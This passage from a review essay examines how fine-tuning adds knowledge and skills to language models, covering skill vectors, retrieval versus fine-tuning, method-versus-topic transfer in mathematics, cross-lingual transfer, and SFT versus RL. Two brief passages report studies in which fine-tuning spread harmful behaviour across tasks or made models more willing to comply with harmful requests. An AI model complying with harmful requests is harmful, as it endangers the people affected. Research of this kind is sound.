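If a model has the facts but can't use them, a developer could try to add the missing skill separately. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, did this by subtracting and adding weights. They trained a model on one set of documents with SFT, then used RL to train it to answer questions about them. The difference between the weights after RL and the weights after SFT is the "skill vector". They then trained a fresh copy of the model on new documents with SFT alone and added the vector:

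final weights = weights after SFT on the new documents + (weights after RL − weights after SFT, both on the old documents)

In one test, Qwen2.5 7B had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it. The base model scored 32.7%. Training on the passage alone raised the score to only 33.5%, and adding synthetic text about the passage to the training data raised it to 39.7%. With the skill vector, the score rose to 56.9%.

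The vector came from other documents, so it can't contain the facts in the new passage. The extra 17 points must come from facts that were already in the weights, whether the model learned them from the passage or in pretraining. A low score after SFT is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to learn the facts.

It is less clear that the vector contains reasoning. Part of what it adds may be closer to a habit of answering questions without a document in view. One way to check would be to add it to a model that hasn't trained on the passage. The benefit also shrank to 5.8 points when the model learned 2,067 passages together.

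The vector also worked on a task with more steps, in which a model had to use software tools after seeing only their names. A vector from film-related tools raised average success in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because the RL reward included points for correct syntax.

Tang and colleagues argue that facts and skills occupy separate parts of the weights, because SFT and RL change the weights in almost unrelated directions. Random changes to a large model would also be almost unrelated, but two separate rounds of SFT made clearly related changes, which makes the result more informative. SFT on new facts also seems to disrupt a skill the model already has. On ten long documents, adding the vector after SFT gave 44.6%, compared with 36.5% when it was added before SFT and 32.9% for SFT alone.

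### Looking facts up instead

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the facts outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with fine-tuning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which took place after their pretraining had ended. Each question was meant to require several pieces of information, and guessing would score 25%.

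| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Further training on the articles | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

The small gain from training on the articles may understate what this method can do, because Yang and colleagues put their adapters only on attention layers. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, adapters placed there stored the least.

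The high SFT scores are also hard to interpret, and Mistral's 81.3% isn't a measure of how many new facts it learned. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same event descriptions, so some test questions may reword training questions. SFT also taught the model to choose between options, which could include learning what wrong options tend to look like. SFT produced similar scores, between 78% and 87%, on a test of ordinary school science, where the facts weren't new.

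Models can also fail to use a fact given in the prompt. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models correct facts that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining, then tested them on multi-step problems that required those facts. The facts helped surprisingly little, and some models did worse with them than without. So when a fine-tuned model fails to use a new fact, the cause is partly a general weakness in reasoning and not only the fine-tuning.

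### Knowledge and reasoning in medical answers

These problems matter a lot in medicine, because a patient's case is often a chaining question. To treat the mechanic with contracted pupils, a doctor has to recognize pesticide poisoning from his symptoms and know that atropine treats it. A model that had learned both facts through fine-tuning might answer a direct question about each but fail to combine them, and suggest an inhaler instead.

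*Knowledge or Reasoning?* tries to score the two parts of such an answer separately. The Knowledge Index is the share of facts in the answer that are correct:

Knowledge Index = correct facts / all facts checked

Information Gain measures how much each step raises the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer. For an answer with n steps, it is

Information Gain = (1/n) × Σ [log p(correct answer | question, steps 1 to i) − log p(correct answer | question, steps 1 to i−1)], summed over i = 1 to n

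Here is an example with invented probabilities, in which atropine starts at 0.20.

| Step | Fact correct? | Probability of atropine afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small pupils, sweating and wheezing suggest organophosphate poisoning." | Yes | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| "Organophosphates break down acetylcholine." | No | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Atropine blocks acetylcholine receptors." | Yes | 0.90 | 0.41 |

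The Knowledge Index is 2/3, or 67%, and the Information Gain is 1.51/3, or about 0.50.

In both medicine and mathematics, SFT raised the accuracy of final answers but often lowered Information Gain, by 38.9% on average compared with the untrained models. The researchers conclude that SFT is still essential in medicine because models need the domain knowledge. They think RL helps by removing wrong facts from the reasoning. This fits the results from Tan and colleagues, in which a reward for correct answers added no facts that the model didn't already produce.

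The claim that SFT harms reasoning is less convincing, because padding the reasoning with extra steps can by itself lower the average gain per step. The gains add up to the total change between the first probability and the last, so a model that took about 64% more steps to make the same change would show a 38.9% fall in the average.

A model can also raise its Information Gain by recalling the answer. If it replaced its three steps with "The treatment for a patient like this is atropine", and the probability rose from 0.20 to 0.90, the Information Gain would be 1.50, three times as high, with no visible reasoning. If the scoring model already gave atropine a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, even perfect reasoning could add only 0.05.

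A language model can probably judge individual facts well. When Feng and colleagues asked two models whether the facts behind their test questions were true and necessary, the models agreed closely with a human annotator. Separating the facts in a medical answer from the inferences is harder, as the human expert's difficulty in sorting exam questions suggests. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by listing the necessary facts in advance and checking whether the model's reasoning contains all of them. If it does and the final answer is still wrong, the model probably made a mistake in reasoning from those facts. This method would score the mechanic's case better than Information Gain does.

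### Is it true that fine-tuning does not add knowledge?

The claim that fine-tuning only elicits knowledge from pretraining is false if knowledge means the ability to repeat a fact. The random codes in the experiment by Tan and colleagues weren't in the pretraining data, so fine-tuning could not have elicited them. The claim is more accurate for RL that only rewards correct answers, and for training on unrelated data.

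Fine-tuning can add facts that a model recalls but often can't use for inference. The models that Dai and colleagues trained recalled over 97% of their new facts but failed at least four in five questions that required chaining facts together. Many of those facts became usable when the models wrote out their reasoning or when the researchers changed the models' internal states. SFT had added the facts without reliably connecting them to what the models could already do. A developer who adds drug facts to a medical model should therefore test it on patient cases that combine those facts, because the model could answer direct questions almost perfectly and still fail most of those cases.

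## Does transfer follow the shared topic or the shared method?

In the best-controlled experiment so far, transfer in mathematics depended more on a shared method than on a shared topic. Models did better on a test after training on the same method in a different topic than after training on the same topic with a different method. It is less clear that they learned a skill, because solutions that share a method may also share a layout.

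Transfer should follow the method if fine-tuning teaches skills, and the topic if it mainly adds facts. Ordinary training sets can't separate method from topic, because probability problems, for example, differ from geometry problems in subject, methods and notation at once.

### Crossing topic with method

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) varied topic and method separately. Their hypothesis comes partly from research showing that human experts sort physics problems by principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by visible features, such as an inclined plane.

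They paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with each of two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means looking for a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Double counting means counting one collection in two ways and setting the results equal. Here is an invented problem for each of the four combinations, or cells.

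| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| **Invariant** | An urn holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. You draw one, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. What is the chance that the tenth draw is red? *The expected share of red balls never changes, so it is 3/5.* | You break a chocolate bar of 24 squares into single squares, one piece at a time. How many breaks do you need? *Pieces minus breaks always equals 1, so you need 23.* |
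| **Double counting** | A club of 30 forms ten committees of six, with every member on equally many. What is the chance that a random committee includes Ana? *There are 60 seats, or 2 per member, so it is 2/10.* | Each of 12 students belongs to 3 clubs, and each club has 4 members. How many clubs are there? *There are 36 memberships by student and 4 per club, so there are 9.* |

A language model wrote 500 problems with worked solutions for each cell. It then solved each problem eight more times without being told which method to use, and three other models labelled the method in those solutions. The researchers kept a problem only if all three agreed on the label.

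They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for five base models on 450 solutions from one cell at a time, with three training seeds, and tested them on other cells. They mainly compared two sources of training data for each test cell.

| Test cell | Same-method source | Same-topic source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariant (PI) | Combinatorics, invariant (CI) | Probability, double counting (PD) |
| Probability, double counting (PD) | Combinatorics, double counting (CD) | Probability, invariant (PI) |
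| Combinatorics, invariant (CI) | Probability, invariant (PI) | Combinatorics, double counting (CD) |
| Combinatorics, double counting (CD) | Probability, double counting (PD) | Combinatorics, invariant (CI) |

### Why a better source cancels out

One cell might simply contain better training data. If the CI solutions were unusually clear, training on them would help with any test, and on the PI test this would look like a benefit of sharing a method. The design deals with this by using every cell once as a same-method source and once as a same-topic source. Goudarzi and colleagues write accuracy as a sum:

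A(source, test) = μ + u(source) + v(test) + w(source, test)

Here μ is the overall average, u is how good the source is as training data for any test, v is how easy the test cell is, and w is anything that depends on the particular pair. Leaving w aside, the same-method score minus the same-topic score is:

- **PI test:** [μ + u(CI) + v(PI)] − [μ + u(PD) + v(PI)] = u(CI) − u(PD)
- **PD test:** [μ + u(CD) + v(PD)] − [μ + u(PI) + v(PD)] = u(CD) − u(PI)
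- **CI test:** [μ + u(PI) + v(CI)] − [μ + u(CD) + v(CI)] = u(PI) − u(CD)
- **CD test:** [μ + u(PD) + v(CD)] − [μ + u(CI) + v(CD)] = u(PD) − u(CI)

Each u appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the four lines add up to zero. If the CI solutions were good enough to add 10 points on every test, the gap would grow by 10 points on the PI test and shrink by 10 on the CD test, leaving the average unchanged.

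Only w remains. It includes the benefit of sharing a method and the effect of anything else that same-method pairs have in common more than same-topic pairs do, and the design can't separate the two.

### The results

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four test cells. The gaps are from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Base model | Same topic | Same method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
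| Qwen3 4B | 32.6 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2.0 | 9.1 | 19.3 | 10.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

The mean gap was 10.8 points. The researchers then repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry, crossed with two other methods. The complement method counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total. The pigeonhole method uses the fact that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. The mean gap this time was 14.3 points, with 200 problems per cell.

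The two designs, each with five models and four test cells, give 40 comparisons, and all 40 favoured the same method. The comparisons aren't independent, because the five models trained on the same problems. Still, the average gap was positive for every model with every training seed, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Full fine-tuning with one seed gave a similar average gap for four of the models but failed to converge for Mistral.

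Same-topic training lowered Qwen's score in all four cells of the first design. In the second, its score on geometry problems that call for the pigeonhole method fell from 65.5% to 36.7% after it trained on geometry problems solved by the complement method. Qwen may have tried to use the complement method on problems where it didn't fit. If so, part of Qwen's gap comes from harm done by the wrong method. The researchers scored only final answers, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

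Similar wording in the problems doesn't explain the average advantage of same-method sources, because the test problems were on average closer to the same-topic sources. Goudarzi and colleagues converted each problem statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close each test problem was to its nearest match in each source. The average similarity was 0.739 for same-topic sources and 0.705 for same-method sources in the first design, and 0.727 and 0.544 in the second. The exception was the CI cell, where the nearest match was more often in the same-method source. That cell also had the largest gap in the first design, at 19.5 points.

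### Could the shared method be a shared format?

The similarity check covered only the problem statements, but the models trained on the solutions. One model wrote all the solutions, so those that use the same method may also share a layout. Every invariant solution, for example, might name a quantity, show that a step leaves it unchanged, and compare its values at the start and end. Any benefit from that layout would be part of w and would not cancel.

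Some evidence suggests that learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the gap. Both sources teach a model how to present a final answer, so that benefit should mostly cancel when the two are compared. It may still account for some of the improvement over the base models, four of which started at 2% or less. The gap also grew with more training data, from 7.5 points with 150 examples to 11.4 with 450, in runs with a single seed. Most of this growth came from same-method training. In the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, so learning the layout alone should probably have stopped helping sooner.

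A model also can't solve a problem with a layout unless it finds the right quantity to put in it. But a familiar opening can prompt the model to use a method it already has, as it did with the doughnut problem in Chen and colleagues' study. Layout and method may therefore be hard to separate even in principle.

In the second design, the gap averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole tests and only about 4 on complement tests. Many pigeonhole problems can be solved with the same formula. For example, to guarantee four socks of one colour from a drawer with five colours, you need to draw 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 socks. A model that had learned this formula could apply it to remainders or to points in a square, which would be a skill, but a narrow one. The pigeonhole solutions may also have been better training data in general, an advantage that would cancel in the overall average but not in individual cells.

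The filter is a bigger concern than the use of language models to assign the labels. Random labelling errors would make the two sources more alike and shrink the gap. But the filter kept only problems whose natural solution used the intended method, so method and type of problem went together. For example, invariant problems may usually describe a repeated step, and double-counting problems may usually describe memberships. The advantage could be smaller on ordinary problems, which often allow several methods.

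Each test cell also has a third possible source, which shares neither its topic nor its method. Results for this source would show whether sharing a topic helped at all, but Goudarzi and colleagues don't report them. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy doesn't identify the mechanism behind the transfer.

### Other experiments that separate topic, method and format

An earlier study, *Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?* (Guo, Didolkar and colleagues, 2024), found no clear advantage for shared methods after fine-tuning. It combined four arithmetic operations with four ways of presenting a problem, so "What is 190 − 8?" and a story about Amy's profit both test subtraction. For two models, training on problems with the same operation as the test problems helped about as much as training on problems with the same presentation. For the third model, it did worse. Training on other operations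 also helped about as much as training on the one being tested. The researchers conclude that the models had adapted to the format. When they put examples in the prompt instead, examples of the tested operation did help more.

The two experiments are compatible if a model needs to see a method to learn it. The arithmetic examples that Guo and colleagues print give only a number as the answer, while Goudarzi and colleagues trained on worked solutions. The arithmetic models also had little to learn about some operations. Mistral 7B, for instance, could already do 99% of the additions.

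Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used a similar crossed design to study harmful behaviour. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models on harmful responses from one combination and tested them on all twelve. The harmful behaviour spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject.

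This also suggests that topic matters less than what the model does with it. But giving harmful advice isn't a method of reasoning, so a shared type of response can produce this pattern without any shared skill. Advice and tutoring also transferred strongly to each other, possibly because the model can tell the user what to do in both. Response format could therefore still explain the mathematics results.

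### From product reviews to word problems

Topic also predicts transfer poorly in less controlled studies. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on nine datasets and tested each adapter on many tasks. The table shows scores on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) |
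|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| Flipkart product reviews (sentiment) | 14.6 |
| Amazon product reviews (star ratings) | 13.0 |
| IMDB film reviews (sentiment) | 12.8 |
| Toxic and non-toxic text | 12.7 |
| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 8.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 9.3 |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.4 |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.2 |
| MetaMath (mathematics word problems) | 45.0 |

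Four of the six classification datasets improved the score, and Flipkart reviews helped slightly more than arithmetic did. Krishna and colleagues suggest that classification made the model more sensitive to grammar, which helps it turn a word problem into the right calculation. This explanation seems doubtful, because PAWS is built from sentences with scrambled word order, and training on it lowered the score.

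A simpler explanation is that training helped the model use ability it already had. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 14.1% when its prompt included three examples. The larger base model could presumably have done at least as well, so its 9.8% without examples probably understates its ability. The researchers also found that classification training made the model less likely to stop before finishing its reasoning.

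These gains are also unreliable. In a separate comparison in the paper, the adapter trained on Amazon reviews scored 3.3% on GSM8K, compared with the 13.0% reported above, a difference larger than any of the gains from classification. In the same comparison, an adapter trained on deliberately mislabelled reviews scored 4.0%, so correct labels made little difference.

Transfer in the other direction was negative. Training on MetaMath lowered the score on Flipkart reviews from 63.6% to 46.1% and on Amazon reviews from 31.8% to 21.6%. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would easily beat both Flipkart scores. The adapter trained on MNLI, another classification task, scored only 5.9% on Flipkart. Scores this far below a constant answer suggest trouble with the labels, so we can't conclude from them that training on mathematics damages a model's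 understanding of reviews. The asymmetry between the two directions may come mostly from how much each test depends on format.

### Changing the language instead of the topic

Translating a question changes its wording but not the facts or the method needed to answer it. If models learn general methods but store facts in a form tied to particular wording, reasoning should transfer between languages better than factual recall does.

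Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, tested this by varying how many facts a model had to recall. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with the facts needed to answer them. They fine-tuned several 7-billion-parameter models in English and tested them in nine other languages, with or without those facts in the prompt. Their measure was:

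Transfer ratio = (share of correct English answers also correct in the other language − chance) / (1 − chance)

The ratio was higher in every language when the prompt contained all the facts. For Llama 2, it fell as the prompt contained fewer facts.

The researchers also built problems that require no outside knowledge, such as sums and deductions about invented names. In one deduction, Alex is "Aurora Vale", everything that is "Aurora Vale" is "Omicron Delta", and the model must conclude that Alex is "Omicron Delta". The ratio was often above 90% for seven of the nine languages. The models could reuse the format because the questions had the same multiple-choice template in every language, but knowing the format isn't enough to get the sums right.

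Lucky guesses exaggerate the effect of withholding facts. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting 70 right in English. If all its knowledge carries over to German but it guesses again, it will get about 55 of those 70 right, which gives a ratio of 57% after correcting for chance. If it knows 80 answers, the ratio is 89%. The ratio therefore falls when a model knows less, even if no knowledge is lost between languages.

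Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, designed a measure to reduce this problem. They asked 20 models each question ten times per language and measured how closely success in other languages followed success in the original one. A score of 100 means equal success. For factual questions, the average score was 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. For mathematics, the averages were 89.6 and 89.1. This supports the idea that recalling facts depends more on wording than reasoning does, although part of the drop on factual questions may come from difficulty recognising names in another script. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

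Training experiments on facts support the same conclusion. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued a model's pretraining on Persian text that never mentioned certain people and things. When the model answered in Persian, it could use only some of what it had learned about them in English.

Reasoning transfers less well when the model doesn't understand the language. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the transfer ratios for knowledge-free problems were much lower in Arabic and Hebrew than in the other languages. The ratios were higher in versions of these models trained further in Arabic or Hebrew, reaching over 95% for Hebrew. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, found that translating only about 20% of the questions into English helped nearly as much as translating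 all of them. The low ratios may therefore be due more to trouble understanding the question than to a missing reasoning skill.

Gains across languages can also come from format. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained seven models on Arabic reading comprehension. GPT-OSS-120B's average score in six other languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8%, with gains of 44 points in Hebrew, a language related to Arabic, and 33 in French, an unrelated one. Models that started with high scores barely improved. The test took each answer from the probabilities the model gave the digits 1 to 4. Letting the models reason before answering helped the same models about as much as the training had. The Arabic training probably taught them to answer this kind of test without reasoning first.

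## Does training on mathematics help in other domains?

Training on mathematics often makes a capable model better at programming and science too. Most of that improvement probably doesn't depend on the mathematics, because training on code, puzzles or even a simple number game can produce much of it.

Most of the evidence comes from a dispute over whether reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A common view is that a model can apply what it learns through RL to new tasks, while SFT only makes it repeat what it has seen.

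### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, visual navigation and a card game in which the model must combine four cards, using arithmetic, to make 24. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved results under the changed rules, while SFT improved them only under the training rules. The RL runs started from models that had already had some SFT, which the researchers found necessary to stabilise the format of the answers.

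Huan and colleagues, who proposed the Transferability Index, found a similar pattern with mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and with RL on the same problems. The table gives scores in percent, and the SFT scores are for the version with long reasoning.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, mean of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
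| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL and SFT did about equally well in science. In programming and instruction following, the SFT model did worse than the model it started from. Huan and colleagues report that the RL model averaged 60.0 on the four "other reasoning" tests, but the scores they list average 51.0, compared with 45.3 for SFT.

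Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, took models trained in the same way and tested them on separate sub-skills, such as calculation, listing all possible cases and spotting errors. The RL models improved more evenly, while the SFT models sometimes did worse than the base model on individual sub-skills. But neither method transferred well to tasks that need little reasoning, which weakens the claim that RL generalises broadly.

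SFT raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 13.0 to 52.0 but lowered its score on OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark, from 27.9 to 25.0. This doesn't fit the idea that SFT simply narrowed the model to mathematics, since a model that gets so much better at one set of competition problems is unlikely to get worse at another. Perhaps many of its OlympiadBench responses were too long to finish, or the scoring software couldn't read them.

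### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some of the reported failures of SFT come from stopping training too early. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long solutions by Qwen3-32B that all reached the right answer. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. The MATH500 score rose from 77.8 to 90.5, but the GPQA score rose only 2.8 points and the IFEval score fell 9.9.

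They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training steps | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
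| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores fell sharply in the first quarter of an epoch, then recovered and passed the base model's, a pattern Ren and colleagues call dip and recovery. Instruction following takes the longest to recover. A study that stops after one epoch measures the model partway through the recovery.

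Truncated responses may explain the dip. Ren and colleagues cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, and responses on GPQA averaged 23,300, so many probably ended before the model had given an answer. In one example from step 40, the model keeps finding that it can't solve its own equation for a geometry problem, and eventually runs out of tokens. The model seems to have learned to start long reasoning before it learned to finish it, so the dip is weak evidence that it lost any ability.

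Learning to finish responses within the token limit can't explain the whole recovery. The final GPQA score is more than 20 points above the base model's, and at most about 3% of the base model's responses could have reached the limit, since they averaged only 1,000 tokens. The later versions also searched more efficiently. Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "try again" in wrong answers on GPQA, and found 25.7 per thousand tokens after 40 steps and 9.9 after 640.

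With the number of training steps held constant, the model scored 59.9 on GPQA after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, but 46.8 after one pass over all 20,480. If it had mainly been learning mathematical content, the larger set should have helped more. The result makes more sense if the model was learning a way of working through problems that improves with repetition.

Ren and colleagues found similar results with solutions from another teacher and with several other base models. But instruction following didn't always recover. On IFEval, Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and finished at 42.3, while InternLM2.5-20B started at 51.1 and finished at 46.9. The results with longer training therefore weaken the case against SFT much more for reasoning than for instruction following. Training too aggressively, with 16 epochs and a high, constant learning rate, eventually lowered scores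 on most tests, including mathematics.

### Is SFT then better than RL?

Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with the RL method GRPO, on the same problems and for the same number of steps. SFT scored higher than GRPO on all five reasoning tests. On GPQA, for example, SFT scored 63.3 and GRPO scored 51.2.

This doesn't show that SFT is the better method, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Their RL run raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to only 19.7, whereas Huan and colleagues raised it from 13.0 to 55.7 with the same base model and RL method. SFT also had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions.

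A later comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), uses the mathematics data from Huan and colleagues but trains the SFT models for only 1.5 epochs. Given the results above, that could be too short for a full recovery. A fair test would need well-tuned runs of both methods.

### Which part of the training data matters?

Ren and colleagues compared several sets of about 20,000 examples. One contained the mathematics solutions with their long reasoning, and another had the same solutions with only a short write-up and the answer. A third, from the NuminaMath collection, had human-written solutions to the same problems, often brief and missing steps. They also used long solutions to programming problems and to the number game Countdown. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs.

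| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, write-ups only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
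| Programming, long reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

Training on the write-ups gives a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from learning to answer properly. They contain the same problems and answers as the full solutions, without the long reasoning, and raised the GPQA score by only 4.2 points. (The paper gives the base model's score as 44.1 in this comparison but 41.8 elsewhere, which would make the gain 6.5.) Including the long reasoning added another 15 points. On IFEval, where long reasoning is less useful, training on the write-ups worked slightly better than training on the full solutions.

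Ren and colleagues attribute the poor NuminaMath results to low-quality solutions. The solutions may also have been less familiar to the model, because people wrote them, while a larger model from the same family wrote the write-ups. Chandra and colleagues found that models learn less from human-written solutions even when these are correct. Either way, a researcher who had used only NuminaMath would have concluded that SFT on mathematics harms performance in programming and science.

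Training on programming helped mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. It raised AIME scores by 45.6 points, compared with 51.3 for mathematics training, and the two GPQA scores were within a point of each other. The subject mattered more on LiveCodeBench, where mathematics training added 17.6 points and programming training added 29.4. The comparison isn't exact, because a different teacher wrote the programming solutions. Still, most of the gain seems to come from something that long solutions in both subjects share.

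### What can a number game teach?

Suppose a Countdown player has to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9. Adding 4 and 6, then multiplying by 9, gives 90, which is far too high. Multiplying 4 by 6, then adding 9, gives 33, which is close. Multiplying 4 by 9, then subtracting 6, gives 30. The solutions in the training data record this kind of search at length, including the failed attempts.

The game contains no chemistry, geometry or programming, so it can't have taught the model facts that help on GPQA or LiveCodeBench. It could have taught the model to drop an approach that isn't working, to check a result before accepting it, or simply to write more before answering. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, and the base model may already have been able to do all of this. But learning how to present an answer isn't enough to explain the result, because the write-ups should have taught that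 too, and the model trained on them scored only 17.0 on AIME, against 41.7 for the model trained on Countdown.

Training on Countdown led to lower scores than training on the mathematics write-ups on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and depends heavily on knowledge. The write-ups don't teach law or biology either, so the difference can't come from facts in the training data. Perhaps practice at searching helps when a model can work out and check an answer, but helps much less when the model has to recall it.

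The benefit for science is also less certain than for mathematics. Training Qwen3-8B on Countdown raised its AIME score from 12.0 to 26.0 but its GPQA score by only 1.9 points, less than training on the write-ups did. InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on both mathematics tests. Because its scores before training were far below those of Qwen3-14B, Ren and colleagues think it knew too little mathematics for better search to help much, which fits the pretraining view.

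Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a similar result for harder mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model only on puzzles in which the answer must satisfy a set of constraints. On a very hard mathematics test, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. SFT on the puzzles added 7 points, standard RL added another 6, and a modified version of the training added the rest. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the gain probably doesn't come just from learning to answer questions.

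### Weaker models copy the length

After the same eight epochs of training on long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's average response on MATH500 grew from 1,700 to 16,800 tokens, while its score fell from 58.9 to 56.2. Its GPQA score also fell, from 14.3 to 9.4. In one response, it found the right candidates for a number theory problem early on, then used its remaining tokens repeating that it should check them.

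Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models imitate the surface of long reasoning without learning how to use it. They also compared how well the trained 1.7B and 14B models predicted the words of 11 long solutions. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a decision about what to do next.

The small model did improve on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0 to 33.7, although the paper's summary describes "marginal or negative gains" on all benchmarks. Its GPQA responses averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit, and it scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of these responses must have ended without a readable answer, so the scores may understate what the model could do with a prompt that made it stop sooner.

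Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning also made the models they tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### When the instructions never change

Longer training doesn't explain the original card-game result, because the SFT models there got worse under new rules as training continued. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) think this happened because every training example had the same instructions. If a king always counts as 10, a model can answer correctly in training without using that part of the prompt.

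The researchers tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. It solved 92% of the puzzles with the old words and none with the numbers. When the researchers kept the new instructions but counted the old words as valid moves, it solved 90%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers. When they trained the model with random words for the four moves in each example, it solved 91% of the puzzles with the numbers.

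In the card game, varied instructions were less effective on their own. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Picture cards count as 10 | Count as 5 | Count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT with reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
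| RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

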